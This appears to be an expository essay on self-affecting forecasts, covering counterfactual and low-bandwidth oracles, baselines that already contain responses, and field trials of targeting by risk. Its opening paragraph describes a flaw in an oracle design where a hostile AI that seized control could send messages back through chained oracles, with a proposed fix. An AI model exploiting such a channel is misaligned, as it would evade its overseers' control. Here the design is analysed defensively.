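Events in the unread world can also make a forecast dangerous. In one entry, the oracle would predict the most useful message its users would send back to themselves after a week without its answer. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message. Oracles with overlapping forecast periods could pass such a message back from much further in the future. Armstrong awarded $150 for finding this flaw. The entrant who found it agreed in the discussion that users would break the chain if, after an erasure, they stopped consulting oracles for a time equal to the period the erased forecast covered.

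Armstrong's example shows how users can make a baseline forecast more useful by changing what they would do if nobody read it. Suppose a funder must choose among a million research projects. A plain baseline describes what the teams would do without the forecast, and most of them might have no money. So the funder commits to picking two teams at random whenever the forecast is erased unread, funding both for a year and comparing the results. The baseline now includes funded work, and the oracle names the team it predicts would beat the others most consistently.

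### Questions that survive being read

Hiding answers is costly, and for some questions it is unnecessary. Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a "low-bandwidth oracle", which chooses from a short list of answers that its users believe to be harmless. Users always read the answer, and the oracle gets its reward afterwards, so its choice can influence the result. Their formal condition for a *top answer preserving* question, one whose best answer stays the same when people read it, is

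argmax E[R(o′) | blank] = argmax E[R(o′)].

Here R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, and argmax means the answer with the highest expected reward. The left side uses each answer's expected reward in the world where the oracle left its answer blank, while the right side uses its expected reward in the world where the oracle gave that answer. If both sides yield the same answer, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, but needs no erasures.

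Imagine an oracle that has to name the share that will rise most next month. With no announcement, X would rise by 10%, Y by 8% and Z by 2%. Being named attracts buyers and adds a further boost:

- With a boost of 1 point, naming Y lifts it only to 9%, so X is the one correct answer and the question is top answer preserving.
- With a boost of 5 points, naming Y lifts it to 13%. X and Y are now both correct answers, and the oracle has no reason to prefer X.
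- With a boost of 9 points, even Z rises to 11% when named. Every answer makes itself true.

The question is top answer preserving as long as the boost is smaller than X's 2-point lead over Y. Users can sometimes keep the boost small. In one of Armstrong's sample questions, the programmer invests discreetly in the chosen company. In another entry, the oracle ranks a million experiments. A program then picks three at random, and people carry them out without knowing their rankings, so the rankings can't affect how hard they try.

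A top answer preserving question can still be the wrong one to ask. Suppose the town asks for a "yes" or "no" on whether there will be a flood. If the oracle leaves its answer blank, "no" is correct with probability 0.6 and "yes" with probability 0.4. If the town reads "no", it builds no barrier, so "no" is still correct with probability 0.6. If it reads "yes", it builds one, so "yes" is correct with probability only 0.1. "No" is therefore more likely to be correct whether or not the town reads the answer, but a town that reads "no" goes without a barrier it should build. The town needs the probability of a flood, because its threshold for building is far below one half.

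### Mistaking the risk for the benefit

The expected gain from acting is (b − a)L − C, where aL is the expected loss that remains after acting. A reader may treat b as the benefit of acting, as if acting removed the whole risk, and so expect to gain bL − C, which is too high by aL. The town would then expect to gain 30 from its barrier instead of 20.

The error changes what the reader does only over a certain range. If acting removes a share r of the risk, the reader acts when b is above C/L but should wait until b is above C/(rL). Between those two points they act when they shouldn't, and lose C − brL. The loss is C(1 − r) at the bottom of the range and shrinks steadily to zero at the top. The range is C(1 − r)/(rL) wide. If baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss per decision is the area of this triangle,

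C²(1 − r)²/(2rL),

as long as r is at least C/L. With C = 10 and L = 100, the results are as follows.

| Share of risk removed, r | Correct threshold for b | Average gain from the correct rule | Average loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.133 | 28.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 4.05 |

The mistake hardly matters for an effective barrier. When the action removes only a fifth of the risk, the mistake loses nearly two thirds of what the correct rule would gain. When the action removes a tenth, the reader would do better to ignore the forecasts and never act.

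The mistake is more serious when there are several possible actions. A reader who thinks any action removes the whole risk will choose the cheapest one. Suppose the town can also buy sandbags, which cost 2 and remove a tenth of the risk. The reader expects a gain of 38 from the sandbags and 30 from the barrier, so buys the sandbags. The true gain is 2 from the sandbags and 20 from the barrier.

A reader who knows what each action does may still not know which one suits a particular person. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) discusses a college that wants to stop students from dropping out. Some students need money and others need help with calculus. In a simple version of the model, each problem independently affects a quarter of students, and a student stays only if they have neither. The college can fix one problem per student.

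Suppose 43.75% of students will drop out and the college knows exactly which ones. If it offers them all financial aid, it keeps only the three in seven whose sole problem is money. If aid for each student costs half of what keeping a student is worth, the programme loses money, so the perfect forecast is worthless. A test that picks out students whose only problem is calculus predicts dropping out less well, but tutoring works for every student the test identifies, so the college gains more than it spends.

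Liu and colleagues prove that, in models of this type, a perfect prediction of the outcome is the best single guide to action for every possible cost of acting only if one action works for everybody. They consider this condition strong and probably unrealistic.

### What the reader must know besides b

A reader who wants to act on a baseline forecast needs several other facts:

- What each available action does to the risk, at least well enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. If help is scarce, the reader needs to know whether the benefit rises with b.
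- What the event and the action would cost. These costs differ between users, which is why *GenCast* reports results for a range of them. Few people write them down: *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) looked for weather decisions that someone had already expressed as cost functions, found none, and had to invent its own for tasks such as protecting crops from frost.
- How reliable the forecast is. Comparing b directly with C/L takes the forecast at face value. If events with a forecast of 0.1 really happen 20% of the time, a user with a ratio of 0.15 should act on a forecast of 0.1.
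- Whether other people will see the forecast and react to it.
- Which default action the forecast assumes. As Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out, doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients are implicitly reading the predicted risk as the risk without treatment. Yet a model that learned from past patients usually predicts what happens if doctors go on treating people as they always have, as *From algorithms to action* explains, so its baseline may already contain the response that the reader is thinking of adding.

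## When the baseline already contains a response

In the example so far, the town had no plans to build a barrier, so its baseline of 0.4 was also its risk without one. Suppose instead that the town puts up a barrier every autumn out of habit. The world in which nobody reads the forecast now contains a barrier, so the correct no-influence forecast is 0.1.

A reader who mistakes 0.1 for the risk of a flood without the barrier will see that it is below 0.133, the threshold for putting the barrier up, and decide that the barrier isn't worth its cost. If the town then leaves the barrier in storage, the risk becomes 0.4 and the total expected cost rises from 20 to 40. The town would have done better without the forecast, even though the forecast was exactly right about a world in which nobody reads it.

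A forecast of 0.1 is still the right one for deciding whether to add something to the barrier. With the barrier in place, the sandbags that cost 2 would save only 1 on average, so the town shouldn't buy them. But the town would be wrong to use the same forecast to decide whether to keep the barrier.

This mistake does the most damage when the default action works well. Let q be the risk without a barrier and r the share of it that a barrier removes. A town that builds by default has a baseline of (1 − r)q. It wrongly stops building when q is above the threshold C/(rL) but (1 − r)q is below it. For r = 0.75, that happens when q is between 0.133 and 0.533. With a better barrier that removes 90% of the risk, the threshold is 0.111 and the baseline cannot exceed 0.1, so even a town that is certain to flood without its barrier would stop building after reading its forecast.

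### When nobody knows what the town would have done

Often the default action is itself uncertain. If the town builds with probability h when it hears no forecast, the baseline is an average over the two possibilities:

b = 0.1h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 − 0.3h.

| Chance of building unprompted, h | Baseline, b | What the reader does | Expected cost without the forecast | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
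| 0 | 0.4 | Builds | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Builds | 30 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | Builds | 24 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | Doesn't build | 22 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Doesn't build | 20 | 40 |

The forecast becomes less useful as the town becomes more likely to act by itself, and abruptly becomes harmful when h passes about 0.89.

When h is 0.5, the baseline is 0.25, although the town's risk is 0.1 with a barrier and 0.4 without one. The baseline would also be 0.25 for a town that never builds and has a risk of 0.25, or for a town that always builds, has a risk of 0.25 with the barrier, and would be certain to flood without it.

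The average is more misleading if the town tends to build when the danger is greatest. Suppose the risk without a barrier is 0.5 after a wet summer and 0.2 after a dry one, and the town builds only after wet summers. The baselines are then 0.125 for wet years and 0.2 for dry years, so floods look less likely after wet summers. A reader who applies the threshold of 0.133 to these baselines will build in dry years and not in wet ones. If wet and dry years are equally common, the average cost rises from 21.25 to 32.5.

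### Repeated forecasts

A town can also get into this position by following earlier forecasts. Suppose that when it hears no forecast, it repeats what it did the year before. In the first year it has no barrier, hears a forecast of 0.4 and builds one. In the second year its default is to build again, so the baseline is 0.1, and the town doesn't build. In the third year the baseline is 0.4 again. Every forecast is correct, but the town is protected only every other year, at an average cost of 30 a year. It would pay 20 a year if it built once and then ignored the forecasts.

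*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives influenza vaccination as a simple example. Risk assessments in an unvaccinated population lead to widespread vaccination. A later assessment finds a much lower risk, which could suggest that people no longer need the vaccine. Something similar can happen with a single risk factor. If a risk score shows that a certain drug leads to emergency hospital admissions, doctors may take patients off it. A new score that links patients' original prescriptions to their later outcomes would then underestimate the drug's danger.

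Liley and colleagues study what happens when analysts keep replacing a score with a new one fitted to the latest data. They assume that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention, that interventions lower the risk, and that each new score perfectly predicts outcomes under the previous one. The scores then either settle at a value that matches the risk after people respond to it or eventually alternate between two values, depending on how strongly people react.

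For example, suppose the risk is 0.4 without a barrier, the town can build a barrier of any height, and each year it lowers the risk by half of the previous forecast. The forecasts run 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.275 and settle near 0.267. If the town instead lowers the risk by the whole of the previous forecast, they run 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 and never settle. Liley and colleagues show that even when forecasts settle, the final one does not in general lead to the fewest bad outcomes that the available resources allow.

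Liley and colleagues discuss using a "hold-out set", a group of people for whom nobody calculates the score. The group loses the benefit of the score, as towns do when an erasure event hides their forecast. A hold-out set reveals the untreated risk only if people without a score go untreated, which they assume. In the town that repeats last year's action, the barrier would still stand if the second forecast were hidden, so the hidden cases would confirm that the risk is 0.1.

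### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known real example comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the rest. Among the roughly 30% of test patients whom the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

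But all of the patients had received hospital treatment. To use the forecasts for deciding whom to send home, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and said that records including patients treated at home would be better.

The assumption failed for at least one group. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that one of the project's models had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the forecasts to decide whom to admit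 could have sent patients with asthma home, because the intensive care given to earlier patients had made their risk look low.

No patient came to harm this way, because the researchers noticed the pattern before the planned clinical trial. They could see it because this model consisted of readable rules. The project's neural networks were more accurate but much harder to inspect, and had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct them for asthma, but didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers therefore decided to go ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

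Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the same records. It also learned the asthma pattern, and it associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but the records could not show whether they had. More records of the same kind would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network hardly improved after about 3,000 training cases, and a million more hospital patients would still not show what happens to patients at home.

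The baseline reflected patients' responses as well as doctors'. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, mentions that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. An accurate description of the baseline would have to include what patients do before they reach the hospital.

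### Unemployed people who were denied training

A baseline can mislead in the other direction if it assumes that people will go without help. Zezulka and Genin write the outcome that an ordinary statistical forecast predicts as

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

where Y¹ is the outcome with help, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and D is 1 if the person gets help and 0 otherwise. For the pneumonia patients with asthma, D was usually 1, so the forecast was close to Y¹. The mistake was to think that Y⁰ must be low as well.

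In the Swiss employment data, the workers at highest risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places on the most effective training courses, so their forecasts were closer to Y⁰. A caseworker who reads a high score as "this person will stay unemployed whatever we do" is assuming that Y¹ is high too. The caseworker may then give the place to someone else, even though high-risk workers tended to gain more from training. Zezulka and Genin report that giving the places to high-risk workers would also narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work, without raising long-term unemployment overall.

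They consider the unemployment mistake harder to detect. If a hospital sends asthma patients home and they start dying, doctors can see that the low-risk forecasts were wrong. If caseworkers deny training to people with high scores, those people stay unemployed and the forecasts look right.

### When measured accuracy hides the harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when a model can harm patients without becoming less accurate by a standard measure, the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the event happens than to a random case in which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

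In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and continues radiotherapy only for the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

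Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%. The new policy lowers the number of survivors per 100 patients from 50 to 40, but it raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with bad forecasts now do worse.

The proof covers a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted event is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC cannot fall after the hospital starts using the model. Whether using the model did harm then depends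 on the old policy. Some patients lost a useful treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, but if it used to treat no one, some received a treatment they would not otherwise have had.

Flood forecasts predict a bad event, and the barrier goes to the towns with the highest forecasts. Here a falling AUC can reflect either harm or success. The table compares the cancer example with two pairs of towns, assuming a barrier removes three quarters of the flood risk.

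| Setting | Old policy | New policy | AUC before | AUC after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients | Treat everyone | Treat those with slow-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | Harm |
| Towns with risks of 0.6 and 0.4 if unprotected | Both build | Only the first builds | 0.56 | 0.34 | Harm |
| Towns with risks of 0.4 and 0.1 if unprotected | Neither builds | Only the first builds | 0.70 | 0.50 | Benefit |

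To tell which pair of towns was worse off, someone would need to know what the towns did before they had forecasts, as well as how far the AUC fell for each pair.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations in which harm occurred alongside a steady or rising AUC without extreme treatment effects. They leave more complicated cases to later work, including old policies that treated only some patients, as the pneumonia doctors did.

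Calibration is a different test of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 survive. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. Treatment either stayed the same or changed only where the change had no effect. In the cancer example, checking calibration would reveal the problem, because only 20% of patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. But a model that saves lives also loses its calibration, so the hospital has to check whether survival rose or fell.

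### Stating the default next to the number

The obvious fix is to publish the assumed default with the forecast, as in "0.1, if the town builds its barrier as usual". A careful reader would then not mistake 0.1 for the risk without a barrier. A reader who also knows that a barrier removes three quarters of the risk can divide 0.1 by 0.25 to find that the risk without one is 0.4.

That calculation is sensitive to errors when the default action is effective. If the barrier really removes half of the risk, the risk without it is 0.2, and if it removes 90%, the risk without it is 1. The calculation also magnifies errors in the forecast. If the forecast is off by 0.02, the estimated risk without a barrier is off by 0.08 with r = 0.75 and by 0.2 with r = 0.9.

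A label helps even less when the default varies with the danger. In the town that builds only after wet summers, the average baseline is 0.1625 and the town builds half the time. A reader who knows both facts but assumes that building is unrelated to the weather would estimate the average risk without a barrier at 0.26, when it is actually 0.35.

The forecaster may also be unable to say what response the baseline includes, because a model can learn from past cases even if nobody recorded how people behaved in them. For example, Caruana and colleagues could only guess why patients with chest pain did well. When forecasts are repeated and each one affects the behavior that the next one learns from, the meaning of "as usual" also changes every year.

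Even an accurate label may not prevent the mistake. Zezulka and Genin argue that people deciding what to do expect a forecast to compare their options. A doctor who hears that a patient is "low risk, if you proceed as usual" may well hear "low risk, whatever you do". Their argument is about how people use language, and they don't test it on doctors or caseworkers, but the same misreading would have sent asthma patients home.

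The town could also change the default instead of describing it, by committing to leave the barrier down whenever an erasure event hides the forecast, much as Armstrong's funder commits to paying for research projects. The baseline would then be 0.4, and the usual threshold would work again. But for a town that builds out of habit, an ordinary erasure adds nothing to its expected cost, while an erasure under this commitment adds 20. Cooper and colleagues rejected the medical equivalent, randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital, as unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. They planned instead to use records from both settings to make separate forecasts for each.

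## Field trials of targeting by predicted risk

Phone companies, schools and health services often predict who will do badly without help, then offer help to the people with the worst forecasts. These forecasts are similar to no-influence forecasts, but the two can differ because people may get help even if nobody reads the forecast, as the pneumonia patients with asthma did. The two are the same when the default is to offer no help and the forecast affects people only through the help they get.

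A randomised trial can show whether a risk ranking finds the people whose outcomes would change if they got help. An organisation offers help to people at random and records what happens to everyone. Researchers can then take any rule for choosing people and, among those it would choose, compare the people who were offered help with those who weren't. One trial can therefore test many rules, including rules that nobody has used.

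### Customers who might leave

Companies often send special offers to the customers who seem most likely to leave. Ascarza tested this practice with two field experiments in *Retention Futility* (2018). A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Ascarza used customers' past behaviour to estimate how much the offer changed each person's chance of leaving. She then compared targeting the customers most likely to leave with targeting those most likely to respond to the offer.

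According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, choosing customers by their response to offers rather than their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, sending offers to the riskiest customers made more of them leave. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison was simulated from the experimental data rather than run as two live campaigns.

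A more recent experiment also found that contacting high-risk customers could backfire. A company sent some customers messages promoting additional services. Customers it already expected to stay hardly reacted, but those with low retention scores tended to become more likely to leave. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) suggests that they may have found the messages intrusive. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports the same main result and appears to describe the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

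The researchers estimated that messaging only the 6.5% of customers with the largest predicted benefit would make the retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than under the company's old rule based on retention scores, and 3.9% higher than with no messages. These figures imply that the old rule still kept about 1.5% more customers than sending nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the harm to customers with low scores. Either the old rule reached some customers who benefited, or the estimates are noisy.

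Some customers are worth more than others, so the best ones to contact may not be those whose behaviour an offer would change most. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the extra profit an offer would bring after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns that used this ranking were more profitable than campaigns that used competing models.

### Reminders to renew student aid

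American college students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two trials in which community colleges of the City University of New York sent text and email reminders to randomly chosen students. In the 2017 trial, half of the 25,167 students got reminders, and 43% of them applied by the deadline, compared with 37% of the other half. In the 2018 trial, which had 40,638 students, the shares were 50% with reminders and 38% without.

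Reminders are cheap, but the researchers asked which students the colleges should remind if they could remind only half. They used the 2017 data to estimate what share of the benefit of reminding everyone would remain under different rules for choosing that half.

| Students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
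| The half with the largest effects, estimated with a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated with a simple model of the baseline | About 75% |

A causal forest is an algorithm that repeatedly sorts people into similar groups and compares those who got help with those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for its share of the benefit is 60% to 77%, compared with 67% to 84% for the simple model.

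Choosing the students with the worst forecasts did much worse than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues think the reminder was too weak to persuade students who were unlikely to apply, and worked best on those already close to applying. Some students had dropped out of college by the time the reminders arrived, and reminders had less effect on them. Reversing the ranking, so that the students most likely to apply came first, would have worked well. Both rankings had seemed plausible before the trial showed which was better.

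The simple model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. As in the model of nudges described earlier, the effect is then largest for students whose baseline forecasts are in the middle of the range. The model gave the best results even though it uses only the baseline forecast for each student. The baseline forecasts were therefore very useful for choosing students, but it was a mistake to assume that students with the lowest forecasts would benefit most.

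### Cash for poor households

An organisation may want to help the worst-off people even if others would gain more. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, examined this conflict with data from a randomised trial of cash transfers in rural Kenya. The data covered 4,749 eligible households, some of which received no transfer and served as a comparison group. The researchers predicted how much each household would consume without a transfer and how much a transfer would raise its consumption. They compared the half of the households that would be poorest without a transfer with the half that would gain most from one. Some households were in both halves.

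The poorest half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most from the transfer, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most. Larger households and those with middle-aged heads tended to gain more, while the poorest households more often had young or old heads.

Haushofer and colleagues then asked which households a planner should choose if an extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a richer one. Even with a fairly strong preference for helping the poor, the planner would choose at least as many households from those that gained most as from the poorest. This result comes from a single programme and depends on the planner's values as well as the data. A planner who cared only about the worst-off would still rank households by need. The researchers suggest that giving cash to those who gain most could strengthen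 the case for other programmes for the poorest, such as ones that remove the barriers that stop them from using help.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched an early warning system that predicts each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the forecasts with the outcomes of roughly 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

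The scores ranked students well but underestimated their chances of graduating. White students with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. That gap is far too large to be explained by successful help, since no estimate of the labels' effect comes close to 45 percentage points. The error was smaller for non-White students, who had scores closer to 0.6 at the same graduation rate. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White students.

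Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of the cutoffs between labels. These students had almost identical scores, so a jump in graduation rates at a cutoff would probably be an effect of the label. The researchers call a high-risk label that works a "self-negating prophecy", another term for a self-defeating forecast.

| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
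|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The high-risk label may have helped a lot, had no effect, or even done slight harm. The study was not a randomised trial. It covers only students near the cutoffs, so it gives no evidence about students with the very worst forecasts. It also can't show whether other students would have gained more from the same attention.

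It is also unclear what help the labels led to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department never collected systematic data on what schools did in response to the scores. If the labels made no difference, schools may have chosen the wrong students, the help may not have worked, or the students may have received no help.

Randomised trials elsewhere have also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial with 41 schools had similar results. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (2026), a working paper on a trial with 2,528 students, reports that a comprehensive support programme had a small and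 statistically insignificant effect on graduation. None of these trials compared choosing students by risk with choosing them by benefit.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could do just as well by targeting whole schools. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, individual facts such as test scores add little to the forecast. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, schools only have to avoid helping students who would graduate anyway, and ranking the others more accurately has no benefit. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in theory. An agency can usually find more of the worst-off by screening more people than by improving its forecasts, unless the forecasts explain almost none or almost all of the variation in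 outcomes.

### Outreach to people leaving jail

In one trial, the people at highest risk seemed to gain the most from outreach. For *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues worked with Johnson County, Kansas, whose mental health centre had enough staff to contact 100 extra people a month. The researchers took people with a history of mental health needs who had left jail in the past three years, and predicted which of them would return within a year.

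They thought people at the highest risk might need more than this outreach could provide, so they tested three levels of risk. Each month, the staff received the names of 40 people from the top of the highest-risk fifth, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two fifths. A randomly chosen control group got no extra outreach. The table gives the results for the highest-risk group over the following year. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the outreach had no effect.

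| Outcome | Without outreach | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

There is strong evidence that outreach led people to use services, but much weaker evidence that it kept them out of jail, although all three measures moved in the right direction. In the two lower-risk groups, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent. The pandemic also disrupted policing and outreach during the follow-up year. The paper's text gives a total sample of 3,221 people, but the group sizes in a table add up to 1,523.

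These baselines included little of the help the centre was considering. Of the 100 people with the highest predicted risk in January 2019, only 10 had any contact with the centre in the following month. That may help explain why outreach worked better for high-risk people in Kansas than reminders did for high-risk students in New York. The people in Kansas lacked a service they could use, while a text message could do little for a student who had already left college. The type of help seems to matter as much as the level of risk, but this explanation rests on only a few trials. The Kansas trial also did not test ranking people by estimated benefit, which might have worked even better.

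### When ranking by risk beats estimating the benefit

The baseline, meaning what happens to people without help, is easier to estimate than the benefit of helping them, because organisations often have years of records of people who went without help. Nobody can observe an individual's benefit, because each person either gets help or doesn't. Researchers have to compare two groups, each with its own random variation, and the difference between them is often small.

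Suppose a charity can help only one of two groups. Without help, 50% of the high-risk group and 30% of the moderate-risk group will do badly. The charity knows these rates precisely from years of records. Earlier studies have shown that help prevents a fifth of bad outcomes overall. The charity could assume that it prevents a fifth in each group, or 10 per 100 people in the high-risk group and 6 per 100 in the moderate-risk group. Or it could run a trial with 200 people from each group, half of whom get help.

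If the assumption is right, ranking by risk is the better method. It sends the help to the high-risk group and prevents 10 bad outcomes per 100 people helped. The trial's estimates of the benefits are right on average, but each has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points, and the true benefits differ by only 4 points. A charity that relied on the trial would choose the right group about 67% of the time and prevent 8.7 bad outcomes per 100 people helped, on average.

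Now suppose the benefits are the other way round, so that help prevents 6 bad outcomes per 100 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the moderate-risk group. Ranking by risk now always sends help to the wrong group and prevents only 6. The results of relying on a trial are almost the same as before. They improve with the size of the trial:

| People in the trial | Chance of choosing the right group | Bad outcomes prevented per 100 people helped |
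|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 8.7 |
| 4,000 | 91% | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 9.9 |

Error from a wrong assumption is called *bias*, and random scatter from limited data is called *variance*. A larger trial reduces the variance, but extra baseline records don't correct the bias. If the charity has to choose between the two methods, it should rank by risk only if it is surer that the high-risk group benefits more than that the trial would identify the right group. That means more than 67% sure for a trial of 400 people, and more than 91% sure for a trial of 4,000.

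The example also shows that more accurate estimates don't always lead to better decisions. When the benefits are reversed, the charity's assumption is wrong by 4 points for each group, while the small trial's estimates are typically wrong by 6 or 7, but the assumption always leads to the wrong choice. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* cites evidence that, even with more than half a billion observations, models built to estimate effects can perform differently from models built to choose treatments.

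Athey and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations based on their student data. The simple model of the baseline did best when the effect of a reminder varied little between students, and the causal forest did best when the effect varied a lot. With half as many students, the causal forest did best only when the variation was very large. They also cite work by Fernández-Loría and Provost showing that choosing people by their baseline can be better than choosing them by estimated effects when those estimates are noisy.

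The charity could also combine the two methods, starting from its assumption and adjusting it only as far as the trial results justify. Athey and colleagues tested a hybrid model that used both the baseline forecasts and the causal forest's estimates. In most of the simulations it did nearly as well as whichever method was best, so it would suit an organisation that doesn't know in advance how much the benefit varies.

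### When people read their own forecasts

These trials measured the effects of help, not the effects of seeing a forecast. The students in New York received reminders, but not predictions about whether they would apply. The outreach staff in Kansas didn't know anyone's risk level, so a high score could not make them try harder or give up sooner. The control groups are therefore close to a world in which nobody reads the forecasts, which makes them a good test of the baseline. In Kansas, more than half of the highest-risk people in the control group returned to jail. But the trials can't show how people would behave if they saw their own forecasts.

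In Wisconsin, by contrast, school staff read the labels and students could learn of them. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Wisconsin high school, who said the system makes students of colour feel separated from others. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, objected that such labels don't give children a chance. These interviews suggest how a label could be self-fulfilling, but they don't show that the labels lowered anyone's chance of graduating.

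The estimated 4.8-point effect of a high-risk label combines any such discouragement with the benefit of any extra help. For example, help might raise the graduation rate by 7 points while discouragement lowers it by about 2. A trial that randomised only the help, and kept the labels hidden, would then overstate what a school could achieve by publishing them. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to randomise both who gets help and who sees the forecast. This would require four groups of students, including one that sees the forecast but gets no extra help.

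## Forecasts conditional on each action

The town with a habit of building, the two villages competing for one barrier and the colleges sending reminders all lacked information about what would happen under each action open to them. They could ask for an *action-conditional forecast*, which contains one forecast for every available action, and compare the forecasts before choosing.

For the first town, the forecast gives a flood risk of 0.4 if it builds nothing and 0.1 if it builds the barrier. The expected costs are 40 and 20, so the town builds. Its flood risk is then 0.1, so the forecast is still correct after the town reads it and acts on it. The default action also no longer matters. A town that builds every autumn out of habit gets the same forecast and keeps its barrier, and a town that repeats whatever it did last year stops alternating between building and not building.

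The forecaster now also has to work out what a barrier does, which makes the forecast harder to produce but easier for the town to use, because the only other facts the town needs are the costs.

### When a correct forecast exists

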